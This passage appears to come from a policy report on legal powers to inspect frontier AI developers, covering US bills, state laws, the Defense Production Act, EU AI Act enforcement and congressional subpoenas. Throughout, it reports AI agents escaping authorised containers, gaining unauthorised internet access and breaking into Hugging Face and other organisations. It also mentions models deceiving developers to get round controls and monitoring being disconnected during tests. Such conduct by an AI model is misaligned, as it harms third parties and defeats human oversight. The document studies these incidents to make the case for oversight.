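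No chamber has passed any of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. Bills lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

### What the laws in force allow

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI developers, but none was designed around inspection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the plan must cover, including independent assessments and the protection of unreleased model weights. The state thus learns how a company says it protects its weights, which falls far short of sending someone to check. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core requirement,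 to write and publish a safety framework, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The confidential summaries that California and New York require on internal models are of some use, but Kwon and Casper's objection still applies because the states can't check what they receive. Incident reports can also miss problems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally define a reportable incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The agents that swapped tips on a dormant wiki injured nobody, so a company could easily have decided that it had nothing to report.

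California may soon go much further. On 7 December its lawmakers introduced bills that would pause work on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed at the companies that build the most advanced models. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred the state from imposing such a new auditing duty, but the revised version would allow it. Because several leading developers have their headquarters in California, the state could place auditors inside them before Congress votes on the idea.

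Officials elsewhere have more explicit powers, and the European Commission's are the most developed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science ministry demand documents from AI businesses and send officials to their premises when it suspects certain breaches. This is a real right of entry, but the penalties are weak. The largest fine in the act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for OpenAI, and the ministry promised not to levy fines for at least the first year.

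China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate when officials inspect their services. A provider has to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and the officials have to keep commercial secrets confidential. But the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Like an American law that applies only from release, they don't cover a model before it is released.

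### The Defense Production Act

The United States also has an inspection power in the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand information and reports from any person, take sworn testimony, and inspect their records, premises and property. The president can use these powers to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support the country's defence.

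The Institute for Law & AI thinks this clause could reach AI developers, and its wording makes that view plausible. "Person" includes companies, and the act's concept of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system plainly bears on both. The clause doesn't depend on whether a company has released its product, so it would cover an unreleased model once an official could explain why the model mattered to defence.

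The US government has used the act on AI developers before, though only to require reports. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used it to make companies training the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main drawback is that a president can stop using the power at any time, and the clause itself expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Each demand would also have to serve a defence purpose, so an inspector who only wanted to know whether a company was keeping its published safety promises would have a weak legal case.

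Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Executives would worry more about the prison term. A developer could also challenge an inspection on constitutional grounds, as it could if the inspection were carried out under any of the bills. The act is best seen as a stopgap. It might allow an official to gain entry after a serious incident, but it does not specify how that official should test a model or what should happen afterwards.

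### Objections to a right of entry

The most practical objection is the shortage of people who understand these systems. CAISI's small staff would struggle to examine every release if Congress asked them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* examines a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Such a rule would constrain companies only when CAISI could meet its deadlines. An overstretched inspectorate may even do harm, since a company could boast that the government had examined its model.

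The institute also gives the best reply, which is that a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry starting from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that the government do the checking first, then gradually hand the work to private firms it has approved while keeping its own authority to act.

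Private verifiers would face the same shortage of qualified people. The July FRONTIER bill requires a verifier to have qualified staff and to be independent of the AI industry, but most people with the qualifications got them in that industry. The bill also doesn't fund a large inspectorate. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress would have to provide the rest of the money, and the government would have to pay enough to attract people who could work for Anthropic.

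Licensing might also favour companies that are already large. OpenAI can employ many compliance staff and wait for approval, while a newcomer that depends on investors may give up or run out of money first. This is a serious objection to MONITOR, which requires developers to get approval before they can reach customers. It has less force against a right of entry, which takes up some staff time and a few desks. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, stressed that the duties rise with a developer's size, and a company that has spent $10 billion can afford to host inspectors.

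But with thresholds that high, if training gets cheaper, a smaller company could build a dangerous model without a verifier ever examining it. The July bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards. Congress could fix this by letting the regulator extend the rules to a smaller developer when evidence about a particular model justified it.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch, is harder to answer. Under FRONTIER each developer hires its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The July text tried to counter this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and Congress's audit office to report every year on their independence from the industry. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because the regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence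 if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a developer for their fees, but under the SAFE AI Act they would spend months among its staff, and some would surely want jobs there. They would also answer to FRONTIER's Under Secretary, a political appointee whom the Commerce Secretary chooses, so a White House that had asked CAISI for informal reports could pressure the new office too. An access right solves neither problem, but it does mean that a company can't get rid of an inspector who resists capture, whereas a company can drop a contracted evaluator it finds awkward by letting the contract run out.

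The last difficulty is delay. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. The July version of FRONTIER was not much faster. It gave Commerce 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and gave developers up to a year after the first licence to hire one. Even if Commerce met its deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, a developer could lawfully wait about 18 months before letting a verifier in.

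OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face about six weeks after the first warning signs in late May. During the gap in either bill, an official with the power to halt a model would have no one inside the company and would depend on the company, a whistleblower or a victim to report a problem. Much of the delay is avoidable. Standards for testing models take time to write and verifiers take time to license, but an official needs neither to read a company's logs. Congress could let the right to read logs take effect on the day the president signs the bill.

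## What the European Commission can demand, and how a developer can contest it

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, mostly through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate a frontier developer's models, restrict their sale and fine a company that doesn't comply (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its officials can ask for source code and model weights. They can't enter a developer's offices to examine a model, although a 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act comes close to allowing it.

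### The powers in the Act

The Act treats models and systems separately. ChatGPT, the product people use, is a system that runs on general-purpose models OpenAI trained. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models. The strictest rules, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

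Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers have to keep on each model. It can also ask for any additional information it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). That could include the logs that Casar said OpenAI had withheld from him. The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

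The current text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself on two grounds. It can check compliance if the documents it obtained were insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk at EU level without trying documents first, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before either evaluation. It can then send its own staff or appoint outside experts, who may use an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another) or other suitable technical means, including source code.

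Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with the rules, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce that risk. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Article 78 allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. It requires them to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need it.

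Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly, refuses access or disregards a corrective measure. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, about four times the penalty for a year of defiance on one count under the July FRONTIER bill. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the Commission's full enforcement powers will not cover models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

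### From the draft rules to the final ones

The Act left the details of evaluations to a separate regulation. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft would let evaluators request source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They could also inspect and change the system's state while working with it.

CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for computer and internet companies, called this access unlimited and clearly disproportionate. It wanted officials to use an API where possible and to seek deeper access only as a last resort. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that "all levels of access granted to employees" would mean something different at every company, PPC Land reported.

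The European Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The main changes are in the table.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Rules adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | A list ending with all the access that the developer's employees have | Much the same list, with employee-level access as an example and not a limit; access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
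| Logs of what evaluators do | Developer may have to disable and remove the logging | Developer may have to disable the logging |
| Objecting to an outside expert | No formal procedure | Developer can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission can end the appointment |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | At any time | By decision, with examples of suitable grounds |

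In the final rules, companies gained more time and a few procedural rights, but the Commission kept almost all of its access. The rules also forbid technical or other constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. Without this ban, a developer might give evaluators a slow connection or a version of the model that refuses most of their questions.

The rule on disabling logs is harder to defend. Evaluators have a good reason for secrecy, because a developer that can see the tests could train its next model to pass them. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, and CCIA Europe points out that the Act obliges developers to protect these models. The controlled environment CCIA Europe suggests, which would keep the logs but restrict who reads them, seems better than switching them off. The final rules allow the Commission to require disabling only as far as necessary to protect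 the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so officials could accept such an arrangement.

The rules on outside experts may disadvantage the people best qualified to do the work, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The agreements METR and Apollo Research have with OpenAI would not bar them automatically but would count against them.

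CCIA Europe also asked the Commission to delete its power to take interim measures, but the Commission kept it. The power lets the Commission keep a model off the European market before opening a formal case, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. CCIA Europe argues that the Act grants such emergency powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't add to the law it implements. A developer could make this argument in court the first time the Commission used the power. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only makes this quicker.

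A developer that receives preliminary findings can see the Commission's file, but only its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted documents, which may include a competitor's secrets. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission. The written defence can't exceed 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for documents or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

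### Whether officials may enter the building

Articles 91 to 93 contain no right of entry. The closest thing to one came on 27 July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the law's main change, which put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions such as systems for law enforcement. ChatGPT and Claude are such systems.

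The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out a new Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect the companies behind these systems remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the inspection decision is lawful.

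An official could therefore enter OpenAI's office in Dublin to check whether ChatGPT complies with the Act, but could not use the same power to examine an unreleased model. The right of entry applies to the AI Office's supervision of systems, and the amending law does not change the rules on models. Officials might still come across papers about a model while inspecting a system. In competition cases, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that the Commission can't directly use documents found by chance for another purpose, but may open a new inquiry because of them (*Dow Benelux*, 1989). A court might well take the same approach here.

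The power resembles two older ones. In competition cases, the Commission can enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal its rooms and, with a national judge's permission, search directors' homes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives it similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines, and lets inspectors demand explanations of these companies' algorithms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* noted that national governments had made the AI Office's inspection powers comparable to those in competition law.

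Companies take competition inspections seriously because the Commission punishes obstruction even when it never proves the underlying offence. It fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal, and International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after an employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. The maximum fine for obstruction in competition cases is 1 percent of turnover. Inspectors under Article 75a must likewise warn a company that it can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. A developer risks a larger fine for refusing to let evaluators test a model than for refusing to let inspectors in.

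### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was headed "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the heading suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

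The word "request" in the heading of Article 91 could mislead a company. In EU competition law, and under the new Article 75a, a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. Under Article 91, a developer must supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. A company that wanted to refuse could argue that a "request" should carry the usual right to decline, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

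On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). The questions covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

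*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and turned to its legal powers, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is good evidence that a legal right to demand information adds something to voluntary cooperation, although the public doesn't know what the documents lacked.

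By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that they could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the powers it had gained four months earlier. It had opened no formal case and, by the spokesperson's account, had not demanded access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

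Even full answers may leave officials dependent on the companies' own definitions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted it as having succeeded at the task, assuming it could have done so. That was a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures, and officials comparing the two sets of results might not notice. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements and to have them explain what they decided. This would take developers little effort and make the documents much more useful.

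### Hungary's proposal

In October, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. They would work inside companies while models were being developed and tested, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reported that Tanács welcomed Amodei's similar proposals but thought companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

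The Commission can already ask for access as deep as an employee's, but only for an evaluation. Hungary's team would stay, and it could halt a model before it went on sale. Both powers would need a new law. The EU also couldn't station officials in California against the wishes of the company or the US government. It could make hosting a team a condition of selling models in Europe, which would give it leverage similar to what a licence gives a nuclear regulator. But developers might then release their best models in Europe later, or not at all.

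### How a developer could object

The outcome of the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit that description. Lawyers have argued since October that the exemption covers both companies' tests.

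The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission only a weak reply. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. A better reply is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not protect tests of a model that is already on sale. It is therefore a strong defence against a demand to evaluate the prototype itself, but a much weaker one against questions about how a company secures its tests in general.

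Both companies did most of the relevant work in the United States, but this is unlikely to help them much. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. An evaluator in Brussels can also test a model over an API without travelling to the United States. A developer could still argue that a particular incident posed no risk "at Union level", which may be why officials asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. That argument would be hard to make about the wiki because it was German.

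A developer may keep the data the Commission wants on American servers. When the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, it asked for employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, and in 2024 the court's president refused, reasoning that companies could otherwise escape inspection by keeping their records abroad. That was an interim ruling in a case about foreign subsidies, but the reasoning would apply equally to a developer's logs. Collecting a fine is harder if a company has few assets in Europe, so the threat of losing European sales may matter more than the fine.

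Proportionality is a more promising objection. For a compliance check, the Commission can demand access to a model only after documents have failed, but an investigation of systemic risk has no such precondition. CCIA Europe's view that the Act makes model access a last resort is therefore right only for compliance checks, and officials worry most about developers whose models carry systemic risk. A developer would do better to accept the evaluation and contest its depth. The procedural rules mention weights, but Article 92 does not. It mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". If evaluators could answer their question on the company's own machines, a demand for a copy of the weights would be hard to reconcile with the duty to request only what is strictly necessary.

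Legal professional privilege, which protects confidential advice from a lawyer, is narrower in EU investigations than most American companies would expect. In 2003 Commission officials searching offices in Manchester copied emails between a manager and a lawyer employed by the chemicals group Akzo Nobel. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, but the Court of Justice held in 2010 that privilege covers only independent lawyers, because an employee depends too much on the company. An earlier judgment limits it to lawyers entitled to practise in Europe. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, as seems likely, the Commission could demand what OpenAI's in-house lawyers wrote about the wiki. Advice from an outside firm in San Francisco might not be protected either.

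A company also has a limited right not to incriminate itself. In *Orkem*, a 1989 case about a suspected chemicals cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a breach, but can't compel it to admit the breach. OpenAI would have to say how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, a question it answered incompletely for Casar, but it could decline to say whether it had failed to assess the risks properly. Since the Commission can usually work that out from the facts, the right gives companies less protection than it might seem to.

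A developer that thinks a binding demand is unlawful has two months to ask the General Court to annul it. Optional requests can't be challenged this way. Bringing a case doesn't suspend the demand, so the developer must apply separately for suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. AI & Partners complained that the draft rules gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and applying for suspension is the closest option they have.

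In May 2020 the Commission, which was investigating how Meta (then called Facebook) used data, ordered the company to produce every document from certain staff that contained any of a long list of search terms. Refusal could have cost Meta €8 million a day. Meta objected that the searches would turn up irrelevant private material, such as employees' medical details, and challenged the order in court (Case T-451/20). In October 2020 the court's president suspended part of the order until the Commission agreed to a special procedure for documents that were unrelated to the company's business and contained sensitive personal data.

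Meta put those papers in a secure online store called a virtual data room. A small number of Commission officials could look at them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present, who could comment before anything relevant went into the Commission's file. If the two sides still disagreed, Meta could take the dispute to a Commission director outside the investigating team. Meta had to hand over everything else. In May 2023 the General Court rejected the rest of its case, partly because the data room had protected its employees' privacy. Meta then appealed to the Court of Justice.

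An AI developer would probably ask for a similar room for its weights and training methods, but the precedent fits them poorly. The court protected papers that were irrelevant to the business, whereas a developer's most valuable secrets are central to its business and may be exactly what the evaluators need to see. Meta's lawyers were also allowed to watch, but the AI Act's procedural rules let the Commission make a developer switch off the logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. A court that ordered similar supervision would therefore have to decide how much of a test the company could see.

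## The case for access by elected legislators

The officials who examine a developer under the EU AI Act work for the European Commission, and the regulator in the American bills would work for the president's Commerce Secretary. If officials found something alarming and their superiors ignored it, the public might never hear about it. Some people therefore want elected legislators to be able to examine developers themselves. Congressional committees can already force companies to hand over records and executives to testify, so Congress could start without a new law.

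### Why a regulator might not be enough

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, needs the Commerce Department's approval to sell its advanced chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Eleven days later the board reinstated him, after President Trump had lobbied the directors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The president had helped the head of a company that his own administration regulates through the Commerce Department, which would also house the new AI regulator.

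Congress was less deferential, even under Republican control. A committee that suspects a regulator of going easy on a company can question both of them. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. On 1 December House members interviewed Huang for 12 hours behind closed doors and came away unconvinced (Viviani, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced*).

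Legislators also need facts to write laws. To define "internal use" of a model, for example, they need to know how developers work, and in August members of Congress knew little more about that than OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to publish. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating the Justice Department's failure to prosecute the culprits in the Teapot Dome oil scandal, and the former attorney general's brother, a banker, ignored its subpoena. The Court upheld the Senate's power to have him arrested, reasoning that requests often fail and that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete".

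A congressional subpoena also avoids some of the gaps in regulators' powers, because it applies whether or not the company has released the model and however much it has spent on AI. A committee could ask for the logs from May and question under oath the engineers who read them. It could also hear from people the company doesn't want it to hear from. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom said they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not excuse them from complying with a subpoena.

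A legislative committee has no power to search a building. Its members can visit a developer's offices, or try out an unreleased model there, only if the company invites them. Legislators who want to examine a developer themselves would mostly be reading documents and questioning witnesses.

### What a committee of Congress can demand

A congressional subpoena has to meet three tests. The House or Senate must have given the committee authority over the subject. The inquiry must have a legislative purpose, meaning Congress could pass a law on the matter. The questions must be pertinent to the inquiry. An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would pass easily, since several bills on AI safety are pending.

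In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a labour organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made its subject clear enough for him to judge which questions were pertinent. It added that Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure. An AI executive could cite the case against a committee that strayed from investigating a security breach into asking about the executive's private politics.

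The company would have trouble raising that objection in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses for soldiers and opposed the Vietnam War, and the group sued to stop the bank from complying. The Supreme Court refused to examine the senators' motives and held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. A developer can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena from a state attorney general, but when the subpoena comes from Congress, it usually has to negotiate, comply, or refuse and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Records held by someone else, such as a cloud provider, are more likely to be handed over, because the provider has little reason to risk contempt for a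 customer.

Congress has three ways of enforcing a subpoena.

| Method | Who has to act | What the person who refuses faces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate alone | Arrest and detention by the chamber's own officers | Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s |
| Criminal contempt | The chamber votes, then the Justice Department prosecutes | One to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000 | The department can decline, and a conviction doesn't produce the documents |
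| Civil enforcement | The chamber authorises a lawsuit | A court order, with contempt of court for defying it | Slow |

The best precedent for making a technology company hand over documents is Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed documents about how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, refused to provide them, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered them. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue, but a judge did not order Ferrer to comply until August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. In January 2017 the subcommittee used the documents to show that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide evidence of crimes. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would probably need some Republican votes to get a similar resolution past a filibuster.

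The criminal route returns part of the power to the executive, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. After the House held two of Trump's former aides in contempt, the Biden Justice Department prosecuted Steve Bannon, who served four months in prison, but declined to prosecute Mark Meadows. In 2027 Congress would have to refer cases to Trump's Justice Department, which might pursue Anthropic more eagerly than a company the president liked.

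A company can also try to delay complying with a House subpoena until it lapses at the end of the House's two-year term. The House that took office in 2025 authorised its Judiciary Committee to continue enforcement lawsuits from the previous term, according to Bloomberg Law. A House with a different majority could drop them.

### Members outside the majority

An individual member can't issue a subpoena because the power belongs to each chamber, which delegates it to committees through its rules. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, but most Senate chairs need the agreement of the committee's senior minority member or a vote. The Judiciary Committee has that rule, so Hawley, who chairs one of its subcommittees, would generally have needed the agreement or the votes to turn his September letter to OpenAI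 into a subpoena. The chairs of the Senate's Homeland Security committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can act alone after notifying the senior minority member.

Minority members of Congress can use a statute that requires a federal agency to supply information when any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, ask for it. They could use it to seek what OpenAI had given CAISI, but not to seek information from OpenAI itself. Bloomberg Law warned in 2025 that companies' papers could become public this way, and that a new House rule on such requests might end up in court. Courts have not settled whether members can sue when an agency refuses. An appeals court said in 2020 that they could, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It is also unsettled whether members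 have standing to sue when officials turn them away from immigration detention centres, which federal law lets them visit.

Members of either party can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. It accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair. GAO can demand records from federal agencies and examine certain contractors' records on their federal contracts, but it has no general right to a private company's files. For example, it could audit how CAISI tests models but not how Anthropic does.

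GAO can learn some things about AI models without a right of access. Associated Press' *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all generated detailed plans for potential attacks in GAO's tests. GAO could run those tests because anyone can query the chatbots, but it would have needed the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

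### Britain's select committees

In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons gives its select committees, which scrutinise government departments and the subjects they cover, the power to "send for persons, papers and records". MPs elect most of the chairs by secret ballot and the parties share the posts, so an opposition MP can lead an inquiry. The power therefore depends less on the government's goodwill than its American equivalent does, but the penalties are much weaker. The Commons hasn't fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880.

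Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, refused to give evidence to a Commons committee on disinformation in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined repeated invitations from the same committee and sent subordinates instead. The committee could only threaten to summon him when he next came to Britain, because it can't compel someone abroad.

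The committee had more success getting evidence from someone who was in London. In November 2018 the founder of Six4Three, a company that was suing Facebook in California, was visiting the city with internal Facebook documents. The committee's chair sent the Serjeant at Arms, an officer of the House of Commons, to the founder's hotel. Officials warned the founder that he risked a fine or imprisonment, and he handed the documents over. The committee published about 250 pages of them, although a Californian court had sealed them.

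A committee that wanted an AI developer's logs could try the same approach with a manager in the company's London office. But a company whose lawyers knew the history might well refuse. The Commons' Committee of Privileges has recommended making refusal a crime, which would require an Act of Parliament.

### What AI companies have handed over

Legislators' letters to AI companies in 2026 produced explanations but few original records. Anthropic and OpenAI both answered Rep. Greg Casar's August questions without releasing their logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar said Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions fully. The company did not say how often a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container over the past year, or which internal systems a compromised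 model could reach.

Casar also listed what OpenAI had left out of its reply: how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, who had made that decision and when, and what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took. He asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, since OpenAI named none in its reply.

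The companies had a better reason for withholding the logs than for leaving these questions unanswered. Casar wanted the logs published, and a record of how AI agents broke into other organisations could help future attackers. That is a fair objection to publication, but it doesn't explain why a few members couldn't read the logs in private.

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the outside review, and asked whether it had denied METR and Redwood Research anything they requested (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, learned of the break-ins, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Settling these questions would require internal records or sworn testimony.

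Hawley's letter of the same day went further, seeking internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions by 1 October, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI publicly answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley had already demanded documents from OpenAI in September 2025, two days after parents told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had endangered their children, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported. The parents could testify without the company's cooperation, but in cases of break-ins or stray AI agents, most of the witnesses are often at the company.

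### What Democrats have promised

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about having to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker has a category for AI companies, but its 23 November entries are all about Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang, other Nvidia executives and its board still owed Congress answers on export controls.

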